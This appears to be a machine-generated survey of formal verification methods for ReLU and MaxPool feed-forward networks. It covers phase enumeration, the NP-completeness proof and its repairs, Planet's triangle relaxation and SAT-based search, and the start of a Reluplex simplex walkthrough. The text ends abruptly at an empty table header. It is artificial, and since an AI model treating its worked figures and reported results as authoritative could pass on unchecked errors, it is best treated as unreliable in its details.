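# Formal verification of piecewise-linear feed-forward neural networks: early methods, comparative studies, and the limits of transfer to continuous-time recurrent models

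## Piecewise-linear networks and the question a verifier answers

Formal verification of a neural network means trying to prove by computer that its output meets a stated condition for every input in a given region. Testing cannot do this, since even a small region of real-valued inputs contains infinitely many points. A verifier handles all of them together and returns either a proof or an input for which the condition fails. Much of the early work was aimed at safety-critical uses, such as collision avoidance for unmanned aircraft, where one rare wrong output can matter more than good average performance.

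For an arbitrary network, this question concerns a nonlinear function of many variables, with little structure that a verifier can exploit. Practical tools appeared in 2017 for a narrower class, networks whose functions consist of finitely many linear pieces. These tools also rely on signals travelling only from input to output. A recurrent network violates this second condition because it feeds its state back into itself, and a continuous-time recurrent network violates other assumptions as well.

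### Networks and phases

A feed-forward network is a directed graph without cycles. Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, allows three kinds of unit besides the inputs. A linear unit outputs a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant, the bias. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes the same kind of sum, z, and outputs max(z, 0). A MaxPool unit outputs the largest of its inputs and uses no weights. Most networks are organized in layers, and a layer with input x computes f(Ax + b), where the matrix A holds the weights, b the biases, and f acts on each sum. Convolutional layers, common in image recognition, consist of linear units that share weights, so a verifier can treat them like any other linear units.

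The *phase* of a unit is the linear piece in use. A ReLU is off when z ≤ 0 and on when z ≥ 0; at z = 0 the two pieces agree, so either label is correct. The phase of a MaxPool unit is the input that supplies the maximum.

Once every phase is fixed, each unit is linear. An off ReLU outputs 0, an on ReLU outputs z, and a MaxPool unit copies one input. The conditions under which the phases hold are linear too. In the first layer, z is a linear function of the network's inputs, so the condition z ≥ 0 cuts the input space along a flat boundary. With the first layer's phases fixed, the sums in the second layer are also linear in the inputs, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer. Each pattern of phases therefore corresponds to a polyhedron, a region with flat faces that may well be empty, on which the network computes a linear function plus a constant. In *A Unified View of Piecewise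 Linear Neural Network Verification*, Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2017) define a network as piecewise-linear if its input region splits into polyhedra on each of which its function is linear. This definition excludes networks with sigmoid or tanh units, which are not linear on any interval.

### Properties, counterexamples and verdicts

A *property* states that every input in a given region produces an output that meets certain linear inequalities. For an image classifier that outputs one score per label, robustness around a given picture is the property that the correct label scores at least as high as any other on every image whose pixels each differ from the picture's by at most ε. A *counterexample* is an input in the region whose output violates at least one of the inequalities.

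A verifier searches for a counterexample by checking whether three sets of constraints have a common solution: the bounds of the input region, the equations of the network and the negation of the desired output condition. "Satisfiable" therefore means that a counterexample exists and the property is false, while "unsatisfiable" means that the property is true. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses "property" differently in its appendix, where the word refers to the constraints on the sought input and output, so a property is satisfiable there if such an input exists.

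A verifier is *sound* if it never declares a false property true, and *complete* if, given enough time, it settles every property. A program that always answers "unknown" is therefore sound. Katz and colleagues also require the verdict "satisfiable" to be correct, which is easier to check because anyone can run the network on the alleged counterexample. The verdict "unsatisfiable", on which a safety claim rests, can't be checked this way.

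These tools rely mainly on three kinds of general-purpose solver. The first solves *linear programs*, which minimise or maximise a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Linear programs can be solved in polynomial time, but the older simplex method, which takes exponential time in the worst case, is often faster in practice. A *SAT solver* decides whether some assignment of true and false values satisfies a Boolean formula. It builds the assignment step by step, backtracks when it reaches a conflict, and records new clauses to avoid repeating that conflict. An *SMT solver* (satisfiability modulo theories) combines a SAT solver with a specialised procedure for another domain. Here that domain is linear inequalities over the real numbers, so the solver can handle formulas that combine them with Boolean logic.

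A ReLU fits the last format directly, since either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z. In *Verification of Neural Networks*, Bollig (2026) uses this to translate any ReLU network, in polynomial time, into a formula of linear real arithmetic, a logic with a known decision procedure. Verification of ReLU networks is therefore decidable, even for conditions with nested quantifiers such as "no two inputs give the same output". The difficulty is the amount of computation it takes.

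### One query for every property

Output conditions can include several alternatives and exceptions. Bunel and colleagues handle this variety by building the condition into the network. For a property c·y ≥ d, where y is the output vector, c is a weight vector and d is a number, they append one linear unit that computes c·y − d. If the minimum of this unit over the input region is positive, the property is true; if it is negative, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

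Logical connectives become layers. "At least one of these inequalities holds" means that the largest of their margins is at least zero, which a MaxPool unit computes. "All of them hold" means that the smallest margin is at least zero, and min(p, q) = −max(−p, −q), so two sign changes around a MaxPool unit are enough. A negation can move inwards until it meets a single inequality, which it reverses. The condition "y1 ≥ y2, or else both y1 ≥ 3 and y2 ≤ 5", for instance, has the margins p = y1 − y2, q = y1 − 3 and r = 5 − y2, and the appended layers compute

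max(p, −max(−q, −r)).

Whatever the original condition, the verifier now has to determine only whether a scalar output can be zero or negative. An output of exactly zero violates a strict property (y > d) but satisfies a non-strict one (y ≥ d). Reporting a violation in the non-strict case is therefore a false alarm, though a conservative one.

A tool that supports only ReLUs can use the same approach, because max(p, q) = ReLU(p − q) + ReLU(q) − ReLU(−q). This adds ReLUs, which Ehlers avoided by giving his tool direct support for MaxPool units. The canonical form lets a single procedure handle a property with many alternatives, which the earlier work on Reluplex had split into separate queries. Bunel and colleagues acknowledge that the form does not make any problem easier.

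### A network with two ReLUs

Bunel and colleagues illustrate the methods on a network small enough to solve by hand. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−2, 2], two ReLUs and one output:

a = ReLU(x1 + x2)

b = ReLU(−x1 − x2)

y = −a − b

The property is y > −5. In canonical form, the question is whether y + 5 can reach zero or below.

At most one of the two ReLUs can be positive at a time, so y equals −|x1 + x2|. Its exact minimum is −4, at the corners (2, 2) and (−2, −2), so the property holds with a margin of 1. A general method cannot rely on recognizing an absolute value, but it can check each combination of ReLU phases.

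| Phase of a | Phase of b | Where the phases hold | y there | Minimum of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | off | x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | −x1 − x2 | −4 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | x1 + x2 | −4 |
| on | on | x1 + x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| off | off | x1 + x2 = 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a linear program that minimises a linear function of x1 and x2 over a polygon or a line segment. Every minimum is above −5, and the four rows cover every input, so together they prove the property. The last two rows are redundant because they cover a diagonal that the first two already include, but a procedure that doesn't detect this must still solve them.

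The same procedure works for any ReLU network, and it is both sound and complete. Katz and colleagues use it to prove that Reluplex is complete, by splitting on every ReLU first and then running the simplex method on each case. But a network with n ReLUs has 2^n phase patterns. The networks on which they tested Reluplex, prototypes of the aircraft collision-avoidance system ACAS Xu, have 300 ReLUs each, which makes about 2 × 10^90 linear programs. Useful verifiers differ mainly in how they avoid most of these cases. Ehlers's tool, Planet, uses a linear approximation called the triangle relaxation to discard whole groups of patterns, while Reluplex runs a simplex-based search that splits a ReLU only when it makes no progress otherwise.

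### NP-completeness

There is good reason to think that no method avoids the blow-up on every network. A problem is in the class NP if every "yes" answer has a certificate of polynomial size that a computer can check in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if every other problem in NP can also be translated into it in polynomial time. Katz and colleagues argued that verification, posed as the question of whether a counterexample exists, is NP-complete. The claim is correct, but their proof had a gap in each half. Sälzer and Lange (2021) found and repaired both gaps in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*.

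The hardness half starts from 3-SAT, the problem of satisfying a list of clauses, each an "or" of three Boolean variables or their negations. The idea is to build a network that evaluates the formula. Every variable becomes an input, with 1 for true and 0 for false. A negation is the linear unit 1 − x. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

which is 1 if at least one literal is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. The output adds up the clauses. Sälzer and Lange work through a formula with three of them:

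(X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3).

If X1 and X2 are true and the rest are false, the output is 3 and the formula is satisfied. If only X1 is true, the third clause fails and the output is 2. So if the inputs are restricted to 0 or 1, the output can equal the number of clauses exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

The proof depends on this proviso because the inputs are real numbers. If every input is 1/2, then every literal, negated or not, is also 1/2, every clause adds up to 3/2, and the network reports all clauses satisfied, even for an unsatisfiable formula. To exclude such inputs, Katz and colleagues added a small subnetwork for each input x that computes ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a tiny ε. They required the result to lie between 0 and ε, believing that this forced x to within ε of 0 or 1. But Sälzer and Lange point out that x = 2ε also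 passes, since it gives 0. In fact, for any ε up to 1/2, every x between 0 and 1 passes. This includes x = 1/2, so the construction as printed turns every formula into a satisfiable query. Sälzer and Lange instead compute ReLU(1/2 − x) + ReLU(x − 1/2) − 1/2 and require it to be zero, which happens exactly when x is 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues also fixed this part of the construction in a later version, using a different method.

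The other half has to show that the problem is in NP. Katz and colleagues proposed using the counterexample as the certificate and checking it by running it through the network. This check is fast only if the counterexample has a short description, and they gave no reason why a counterexample with reasonably few digits should exist. Sälzer and Lange use the ReLU phases as the certificate instead. A phase pattern takes one bit per ReLU, and checking it means solving one linear program, as in a row of the table above. The difficulty of verification therefore lies in choosing the phases, and the real-valued inputs add none. Verification thus takes polynomial time for networks with a bounded number of ReLUs, however many linear units they contain. The extended version, *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022), also recovers the original argument. A solvable linear program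 with rational coefficients has a solution of polynomial size, so a short counterexample exists whenever there is any counterexample.

One might hope that the hardness comes from the odd networks in the proof. Sälzer and Lange close off most of that hope. A single hidden layer and a single output are enough, and so are weights and biases restricted to three values: zero, one positive number and one negative number. Their one-layer construction fits the canonical query neatly. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, and inputs in [0, 1], rearranging it gives the function

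n/2 − Σ|xi − 1/2| + Σ ReLU(1 − q1 − q2 − q3),

where the first sum runs over the variables and the second over the clauses. Each absolute value takes two ReLUs, which makes 2n + m in all. The function is never negative, and it reaches zero exactly when the formula is satisfiable.

NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and Katz and colleagues expected many practical instances to be far easier, as with SAT solvers. When a property is false, a counterexample is always a short certificate of that. Most complexity theorists doubt that NP is closed under complement, and unless it is, some true properties have no short certificate, so a proof of safety may be very long.

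### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Because verification is NP-complete, no verifier runs in polynomial time on all networks if P differs from NP. A running time such as 2^√n, which is less than exponential, would still be possible. To rule out such times, complexity theorists relied on a further assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that 3-SAT with n variables needs time exponential in n. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999 (许, 2026, *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*).

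The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 an OpenAI model found an algorithm that beats the bound, with a proof checked in the Lean proof assistant. Fortnow and Gasarch (2026) reported the news on their weblog, *Computational Complexity*, on 28 October, in a post Lance Fortnow titled "The Exponential Time Refutation". The running time grows roughly like exp(n/√log n), according to Aaronson (2026), in *Archive for the ‘Complexity’ Category*. The exponent still rises with n, but more slowly than any fixed multiple of n.

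The consequences for verification are limited. The problem is still NP-complete, since that proof never used the hypothesis, and P versus NP remains open. However, any argument that relied on the hypothesis to show that verifying n ReLUs must take time exponential in n now fails. Enumerating the phases means considering 2^n combinations, but nobody has shown that every method must take that many steps. The new algorithm does not necessarily give a faster verifier either. The reduction turns formulas into networks, while going the other way means expressing a linear program in Boolean clauses, and the additional variables can cancel the speedup. The speedup also begins only far beyond any practical size. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses.

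### Work before 2017

Bunel and colleagues credit Zakrzewski with proposing the first verification method, in 2001, for networks with one hidden layer. They group it with approaches that assume a twice-differentiable network, which excludes ReLUs. In 2010, Pulina and Tacchella proposed a method for smooth activation functions that combined an SMT solver with abstraction refinement. It solves a coarse approximation of the network and refines the approximation when it produces a spurious counterexample. According to Ehlers, their networks had 6 nodes. Katz and colleagues, who include a 2012 paper by the same pair in their assessment, put the limit of such tools at a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 nodes. In 2015, Scheibler and colleagues tried to verify a network controlling an inverted pendulum and found 26 nodes hard even after extending their solver, iSAT3. The solver also had to handle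 the pendulum's nonlinear motion, so the difficulty did not come only from verifying the network.

ReLU networks, unlike networks with smooth activations, can be split into a finite number of linear cases, but the first methods to exploit this gave up some generality. In 2016, Bastani and colleagues considered only input regions small enough for every ReLU to stay in one phase. For a network with n ReLUs, this leaves one linear program instead of 2^n, but it verifies only an approximation of the desired property. Huang and colleagues, in the same year, propagated constraints from layer to layer, relied partly on discretisation, and addressed only robustness. General SMT solvers could handle the full problem, but they had to work through so many phase combinations that they could verify only very small networks.

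## Bounding neurons and searching over phases: Planet

In a plain SMT encoding, a ReLU adds no linear constraint until the solver has chosen its phase, so the solver has to make many choices before it can rule anything out. Planet, Ehlers's tool, instead begins by computing a range for each neuron and using these ranges to build a linear approximation of the entire network. A SAT solver then searches over the phases that are still undecided.

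### The range of each neuron

The first step needs bounds on the inputs, which are usually known. Pixel intensities lie between 0 and 1, and engineers often scale other inputs to [0, 1] or [−1, 1] before training. *Interval arithmetic* carries these bounds through the network. The smallest possible value of a weighted sum comes from taking the lower bound of every input with a positive weight and the upper bound of every input with a negative weight. The largest comes from taking the opposite bounds. A ReLU then changes any negative bound to 0.

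These bounds settle some phases. If the weighted sum of a ReLU lies in [l, u], the ReLU is always on when l ≥ 0 and always off when u ≤ 0. Its phase is undecided only when l < 0 < u.

In the network with two ReLUs from the previous section, x1 and x2 range over [−2, 2], so x1 + x2 and −x1 − x2 both range over [−4, 4]. Both ReLUs are undecided, with outputs a and b in [0, 4], so interval arithmetic puts y = −a − b in [−8, 0]. The lower bound of −8 is too low to prove the property y > −5. No input reaches it, because a = 4 requires x1 = x2 = 2 and b = 4 requires x1 = x2 = −2. The survey *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2019) explains that interval bounds are loose because interval arithmetic does not track how hidden neurons depend on each other.

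### The triangle relaxation

The second step recovers part of that dependence. Let c be the weighted sum of an undecided ReLU and d its output. Over the range [l, u], the graph of the ReLU runs from (l, 0) to (0, 0) and then up to (u, u). Planet replaces it with the triangle that has these three corners:

d ≥ 0

d ≥ c

d ≤ u(c − l)/(u − l)

The last constraint is the straight line from (l, 0) to (u, u). All three corners of the triangle lie on the ReLU's graph, and any linear inequality that holds at the corners holds on the whole triangle. Any tighter linear constraints on c and d would therefore exclude points on the graph. This holds for a single ReLU with given bounds, but constraints that treat several ReLUs together can be tighter.

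For the example, write s for x1 + x2. Both ReLUs have l = −4 and u = 4, and their weighted sums are s and −s, so the third constraint gives

a ≤ (s + 4)/2

b ≤ (4 − s)/2.

Adding these gives a + b ≤ 4, so y ≥ −4, and the property holds without any search. This bound equals the true minimum. The relaxation admits states the network cannot reach, such as s = 0 with a = b = 2, but they do not lower the minimum here.

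*Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) applies Planet's method to the same example and gives −3 and 5 as the refined bounds on y. Neither bound follows from the constraints. The lower bound is wrong because y reaches −4, and the upper bound is looser than the 0 obtained by interval arithmetic. The paper still correctly concludes that Planet proves this property before its search begins.

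Other methods use the same triangle. Antal, Masara and Ábrahám (2023), in *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family of Piece-wise Linear Activation Functions*, propagate a set of possible values through the network layer by layer. Their exact method splits the set in two at each undecided ReLU, so the number of sets can grow exponentially. With the triangle constraints they need only one set, but the method is no longer complete. They also treat the leaky ReLU, which outputs γc instead of 0 when c is negative, for some γ between 0 and 1. The triangle then has its left corner at (l, γl).

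A MaxPool unit with inputs c1, …, ck and lower bounds l1, …, lk gets similar constraints:

d ≥ ci for every i

d ≤ (c1 + … + ck) − (l1 + … + lk) + max(l1, …, lk)

To see why the second one holds, suppose cj is the largest input, so that d = cj. The other inputs add up to at least the sum of their lower bounds, which is the total of all the lower bounds minus lj. And lj is no greater than the largest lower bound.

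Ehlers describes these as the tightest linear constraints for a MaxPool unit, but they are the tightest only if one ignores the inputs' upper bounds. A ReLU is the maximum of c and 0, and applying the MaxPool formula to it gives d ≤ c − l. In the example this means a ≤ s + 4, twice what the triangle allows. Ostrovsky, Barrett and Katz (2022), in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verifying Convolutional Neural Networks*, add constraints that use the upper bounds. For one input in [0, 1] and another, c2, in [0, 2], they add d ≤ 1 + c2/2. When both inputs are at their maximum, this gives the correct output of 2, while the older constraint allows 3. According to Ostrovsky and colleagues, the max function has received much less attention than the ReLU and still has no standard relaxation.

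### Tightening the ranges

The triangle's greatest height above the ReLU is −ul/(u − l), at c = 0, so narrower ranges give a better approximation. Planet finds these ranges by solving two linear programs for each neuron, one to minimise its value and one to maximise it. The constraints are the input bounds, the equations of the linear units, the relaxations of the other units and the negated property. The new ranges give smaller triangles, and Planet can then repeat the process with them.

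Because the negated property is among the constraints, the ranges cover only the values that a neuron could take in a counterexample. Suppose both inputs of the example range over [−1, 2] and the property is y > −3. This property is false, since (2, 2) gives −4. Interval arithmetic puts s in [−2, 4] and leaves both ReLUs undecided. Their triangles give a ≤ 2(s + 2)/3 and b ≤ (4 − s)/3, and therefore

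a + b ≤ (s + 8)/3.

A counterexample must have a + b ≥ 3, so s must be at least 1, which means a is on and b is off. In the next round, a = s and b = 0, so s must be at least 3. With every phase fixed, any solution of the linear program contains a counterexample. Without the negated property, the same linear programs would have left s in [−2, 4]. But the tighter ranges apply only to this property and must be recomputed for any other.

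If a linear program has no solution at this stage, no counterexample exists and the property is true. This happens in the original example, where y ≤ −5 contradicts y ≥ −4. Otherwise Planet repeats the process until the ranges change by less than 1.0 in total. On large networks it stops after 5,000 updates, provided it has updated each neuron at least three times. According to *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, recent studies have again found it useful to account for the output constraints.

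### The search over phases

When the ranges are not enough to determine whether the property holds, Planet uses MiniSat, an open-source SAT solver whose main loop Ehlers modified. Each ReLU has one Boolean variable for "off" and one for "on", and each MaxPool unit has one for every input that could supply the maximum. Additional clauses ensure that each unit has exactly one phase.

Planet runs the fastest steps first. MiniSat performs its usual *unit propagation*, which sets the last literal in a clause to true if all the others are false. Planet then propagates the neurons' ranges to find phases that follow from those already chosen, which takes time linear in the size of the network. For instance, suppose a MaxPool unit takes its inputs from two ReLUs, r1 with outputs in [0, 1.5] and r2 with outputs in [0.1, 2]. r2 must be on because its output is always positive. If MiniSat turns r1 off,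 its output is 0, so the MaxPool unit must copy r2. Planet can also infer phases backwards, from a unit's output to its inputs. If the range of r2 started at 0 instead, and the MaxPool unit had to output at least 0.5, then turning r1 off would force r2 on.

Planet solves a linear program only when these steps find nothing new. The program combines the approximation and the negated property with linear constraints for each phase chosen so far. For an off ReLU, these are c ≤ 0 and d = 0. For an on ReLU, d ≤ c is enough, because the triangle already includes d ≥ c. The paper prints this inequality the wrong way round, and that version would add nothing. For a MaxPool unit, d equals the chosen input.

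The approximation admits every true behaviour of the network, so if the program has no solution, no choice of the remaining phases can lead to a counterexample. A solution may be spurious, so if there is one, MiniSat chooses a phase for another unit. Once every unit has a phase, the program is exact, and a solution means that the property is false. If MiniSat rules out every combination of phases, the property is true.

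Planet saves work by rejecting partial assignments of phases. With 30 undecided ReLUs, if the phases chosen for the first five contradict each other, one linear program rules out all 2^25 (about 34 million) patterns that contain them. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* includes a simplified version of Planet that leaves the SAT solver unmodified and checks only complete assignments. This version is easier to program but loses part of the saving.

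### Learning from feasible programs

Most checks of a partial choice find a solution. To make use of these cases too, Planet minimizes the total output of the ReLUs without a chosen phase. This pushes each output down towards max(c, 0), its correct value. Many units reach exactly that value, and Planet records that their phases are compatible with the choices made so far. If MiniSat later picks those phases, Planet does not need to solve a new linear program.

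The minimum can also produce a new clause. If the minimum is above zero, at least one of the ReLUs without a chosen phase must be on, because their total output would be zero if they were all off.

Both effects appear in the example if the inputs range over [−2, 2] again and the property is y > −3. Tightening does not help, because there are counterexamples at both ends, where s is 4 or −4. In the relaxation, a + b is at least 3 in any counterexample, so Planet learns that a or b must be on. Suppose MiniSat turns a on. The next linear program minimises b and finds 0, with s between 3 and 4. This solution matches the values the network computes. Planet records "b off" as compatible, and when MiniSat picks it, all phases are fixed and the property is false.

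This inference is less reliable with MaxPool units. The quantity that Planet minimises also includes a tenth of each MaxPool output. The paper allows the new clause only if every MaxPool output in the solution equals one of its inputs, but this condition is not sufficient. For example, a MaxPool unit m might have two inputs that range over [0, 40], and a ReLU r might have the weighted sum 1 − m/20. The minimum of r + m/10 is then 1, at m = 0 and r = 1, where the condition holds. The clause would therefore force r on, even though r is off whenever m is above 20. If the only counterexamples have m above 20, a tool that follows the printed rule could miss them. On the queries that Ehlers ran, however, Planet's verdicts never contradicted those of the SMT solver Yices.

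### Short conflict clauses

When a linear program has no solution, Planet looks for the units whose phases contribute to the contradiction, using *elastic filtering*, a technique Chinneck and Dravnieks published in 1991. A clause forbidding the entire current combination of phases would also be correct, but it would rule out very little if it mentioned dozens of units, most of them irrelevant.

The method loosens the constraints of each chosen phase with a nonnegative slack variable. For a ReLU in the on phase, d ≤ c becomes d ≤ c + σ. A linear program then minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. Planet sets the largest slack to zero, which enforces that phase strictly, and solves the program again. It repeats this until the program has no solution. The phases enforced by then contradict each other, and the new clause involves only those.

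Suppose the example has a third ReLU, e = ReLU(x1 − x2), which has no influence on y, and MiniSat has turned e, a and b on, in that order, while looking for a violation of y > −3. With a and b both on, s has to be 0, so y is 0 and the program has no solution. In the loosened program, the slacks of a and b must add up to at least 3, while e needs no slack. Planet enforces one of the two, say a, after which b alone still needs a slack of at least 3. Enforcing b as well leaves no solution. The resulting clause rules out a and b both being on. Because it does not include e, it also applies to the half of the search in which e is off.

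The procedure does not check that each enforced phase is needed, so the clause is not always as short as possible. Ehlers reports that filtering still made the clauses much shorter.

Elastic filtering requires solving one additional linear program for each enforced phase. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *DeepCDCL*, used it in their verifier and found that it often took a significant amount of time, so they moved it to separate threads to keep the main search from waiting. To illustrate the speedup from learned clauses, they chose one digit-recognition query on which their tool explored 17 states, compared with 179 for Marabou, the verifier on which they built it. On false properties in digit recognition, however, their tool solved fewer queries than Marabou.

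### The vehicle-collision queries

Ehlers tested Planet on two tasks, using a computer with a 1.6 GHz Intel Core i5-4200U processor and 8 GB of memory. Each tool ran on a single thread. Planet solved its linear programs with GLPK, a free solver.

The first task is to predict whether two vehicles on curved paths will collide. The network has six inputs: the relative position of the vehicles in two dimensions, the speed and starting direction of the second vehicle, and the rotation speeds of both. A simulator generated 3,000 labelled examples, half of them collisions. The examples exclude near misses, in which the vehicles' safety margins overlap but the vehicles do not touch. The network consists of 40 linear units, a layer of MaxPool units with four inputs each, 19 ReLUs and two output ReLUs.

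The queries were used to find how far the inputs can move before the network's classification changes. For each of the first 100 examples, a bisection search looked for the largest ε between 0 and 0.05 such that all inputs within ε of the example receive the same label. Reaching the chosen precision of 0.002 takes five steps, so there were 500 queries in total. Bisection converges on the ε at which the verdict changes, and Bunel and colleagues, who reused these queries in 2020, point out that some lie extremely close to the boundary between true and false properties. Such queries test a verifier's accuracy as well as its speed.

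Each query had a time limit of one hour. Ehlers compared Planet with Yices and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and integer programs. Both ran once on the plain encoding and once with Planet's linear constraints added. The order, from slowest to fastest, was:

1. Gurobi on the plain encoding
2. Yices on the plain encoding
3. Yices with the linear constraints
4. Planet
5. Gurobi with the linear constraints

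Both solvers were too slow for practical use without the constraints. With them, Gurobi was a little faster than Planet on most queries, even though its times include computing the constraints.

The same constraints moved Gurobi from last place to first, which suggests that much of the improvement comes from the linear approximation. The comparison gives no evidence that Planet's specialised search is better than a good general solver with the same information. But it doesn't show that the search is worse, because Planet spends most of its time solving linear programs with GLPK, which is far less optimised than Gurobi. Yices was also at a disadvantage because it uses exact arithmetic while the other tools round. Ehlers reports no runs without elastic filtering or phase inference, so their separate contributions are unknown.

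### The digit-recognition queries

The second task uses MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 × 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network is a simplified version of LeNet, an early convolutional network, with a convolutional layer of 507 linear units, 48 MaxPool units with 16 inputs each, 8 ReLUs and 10 output ReLUs. The paper gives 1,341 nodes in total, but the layers as listed, including the 784 inputs, add up to 1,357. The network classifies 95.05% of the test images correctly.

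The number of phase combinations is

16^48 × 2^8 × 2^10 = 2^210,

or about 1.6 × 10^63. The paper prints this product with the result 2^162, which is a slip. Nearly all of these combinations come from the MaxPool units, as the network has only 18 ReLUs.

Some queries search for an image that the network classifies as a 2 with a score at least δ higher than every other score. The others test whether adding noise to a picture of a 3 can make the network classify it as a 4. The noise cannot change pixels at most three away from the edge.

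| Image sought | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|
| A 2 with a margin of δ = 20 | Found | 4 min 25 s |
| A 2 with a margin of δ = 30 | Found | 32 min 35 s |
| A 2 with a margin of δ = 35 | No verdict | Stopped after 4 h |
| A 2 with a margin of δ = 50 | None exists | 4 min 41 s |
| The 3 classified as a 4, each pixel changed by at most 8% | None exists | 1 min 47 s |
| The 3 classified as a 4, each pixel changed by at most 12% | No verdict | Stopped after 4 h |
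| The 3 classified as a 4, noise differing by at most 5% between adjacent pixels | None exists | 9 min 2 s |

Gurobi with the linear constraints also failed to settle the query with δ = 35 in four hours.

All seven queries concern the same network, yet some take minutes and others more than four hours. The largest achievable margin is between 30 and 50, and Planet is slow near that value and fast well away from it. The running time for one property is therefore a poor guide to the running time for a slightly stronger property of the same network. During the 12% query, Planet learned long conflict clauses, each of which excludes few combinations.

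The last query shows an advantage of Planet's support for any linear constraints on the input. The query limits the difference between the noise on adjacent pixels, which models smooth disturbances such as stains on scanned paper. A single pixel may change by much more than 12%, as long as its neighbours change with it. Even so, Planet settled this query in nine minutes.

These robustness results cover only one picture and one wrong label. To prove that noise of 8% never changes the classification of this 3, Planet would also have to rule out the other eight wrong digits.

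### Limits of the method

The most immediate limit is the time needed to solve the linear programs. Ehlers had to simplify LeNet because computing a lower bound for one neuron of the original network took more than 30 minutes. Planet needs a lower and an upper bound for every neuron before it starts its search.

Planet also has no branching heuristic designed for neural networks. MiniSat chooses the next phase to try by general rules for Boolean formulas, which do not depend on how strongly a unit affects the output. Ehlers acknowledges this gap and describes the tool as fragile and prone to timeouts on difficult properties. Liu and colleagues make the same point about branching and add that Planet does not fully use what a chosen phase implies for the bounds of other neurons.

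The example illustrates this second criticism. With inputs in [−2, 2], turning a on means that s ≥ 0, so the weighted sum of b is at most 0 and b must be off. Planet's linear program includes s ≥ 0 but keeps the triangle for b built from the original range [−4, 4], which still allows b to be as large as 2 at s = 0. Recomputing the range of b after the choice would remove the error and settle b's phase. Bunel and colleagues build on this observation by recomputing ranges during the search, which requires solving more linear programs.

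Planet computes in double precision and makes little allowance for rounding errors. When it compares two neuron values during the search, it treats one as smaller only if they differ by at least 0.0001. Ehlers considered this margin sufficient for these experiments because the networks were trained with Caffe, a deep-learning framework that tended not to produce degenerate weights. Planet's agreement with Yices, which computes exactly, supports that judgement, but only for queries that both tools could finish. The margin does not protect against errors inside GLPK. If GLPK wrongly reports that a linear program has no solution, Planet discards a part of the search that may contain a counterexample, so it may declare a false property true.

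## Repairing violated ReLUs inside the simplex method: Reluplex

Planet leaves its linear-program solver unchanged and calls it whenever it needs to check new phases. Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues published in the same year, modifies the solver. It searches for a counterexample with the simplex method, temporarily allowing values that violate the ReLU constraints, and corrects the violations one at a time. It chooses a phase for a ReLU only if that ReLU's constraint is violated repeatedly.

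### The simplex method

Reluplex needs only the part of the simplex method that finds a solution to linear constraints, and not the part that then optimises it. The constraints are equations between variables, together with bounds on each variable. For the network with two ReLUs, write s for the weighted sum that enters a, and t for the one that enters b. The equations are

s = x1 + x2

t = −x1 − x2

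y = −a − b.

The bounds are [−2, 2] for x1 and x2, [−4, 4] for s and t, and [0, 4] for a and b, and the negated property is y ≤ −5.

The method keeps a *current assignment*, which gives every variable a value. The assignment always satisfies the equations but may violate some bounds. A variable is *basic* if it stands alone on the left side of an equation, and *non-basic* otherwise. The solver can change a non-basic variable directly, then use the equations to update the basic variables.

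To change a basic variable, the solver first performs a *pivot*. It solves the variable's equation for one of the non-basic variables on the right and substitutes the result into the other equations. For example, y = −a − b becomes b = −y − a. This makes y non-basic, so the solver can set it to −5.

A pivot helps only if the non-basic variable can move in the required direction. If a basic variable violates a bound and no variable in its equation can move in the direction needed to correct it, the constraints have no solution. For instance, when a and b are both at their upper bound of 4, y is −8 and cannot go lower, so the constraint y ≤ −9 cannot be met. Pivots rewrite the equations without changing their solutions, so the original constraints have no solution either. If all variables are within their bounds, the assignment is a solution. Suitable rules for choosing the pivots, such as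 Bland's rule, guarantee that the method stops.

### The Reluplex rules

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, one for its input (the weighted sum) and one for its output. The equations do not connect them, so they may disagree. The search repeats these steps:

1. If a variable is out of bounds, repair it with ordinary simplex steps. If that is impossible, the current branch contains no counterexample.
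2. If all variables are within bounds and every output equals max(0, input), stop. The assignment is a counterexample.
3. Otherwise, pick a ReLU whose variables disagree. Either set its output to max(0, input) or set its input to the output, with a pivot beforehand if that variable is basic. Then return to step 1.
4. If the same ReLU has needed too many repairs, split the problem in two, with the ReLU off in one branch and on in the other.

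Katz and colleagues set the limit at five repairs, a number they found by experiment. The limit also guarantees termination, since Reluplex can split each ReLU only once on any branch. In the worst case, Reluplex still has to solve one linear program for every phase pattern.

Until a split, the linear constraints on an undecided ReLU are weak. Bunel and colleagues list three, for an input c with upper bound u and an output d:

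d ≥ 0

d ≥ c

d ≤ u

In the example, these constraints allow x1 = x2 = 0 with a = b = 4, which gives y = −8, the same bound as interval arithmetic. Planet's triangle relaxation gives −4, which proves the property with the first linear program. Reluplex's bound is looser because its third constraint allows an output of 4 for any input, even when s is −4 and the true output is 0. Reluplex therefore needs repairs and splits to prove the same property.

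### The example up to the split

The following run starts with every variable at 0 and omits bound tightening, which comes later. Bunel and colleagues print the states after steps 2 and 4, and the remaining steps follow from the same rules.

| Step | x1 | x2 | s | t | a | b | y | Problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
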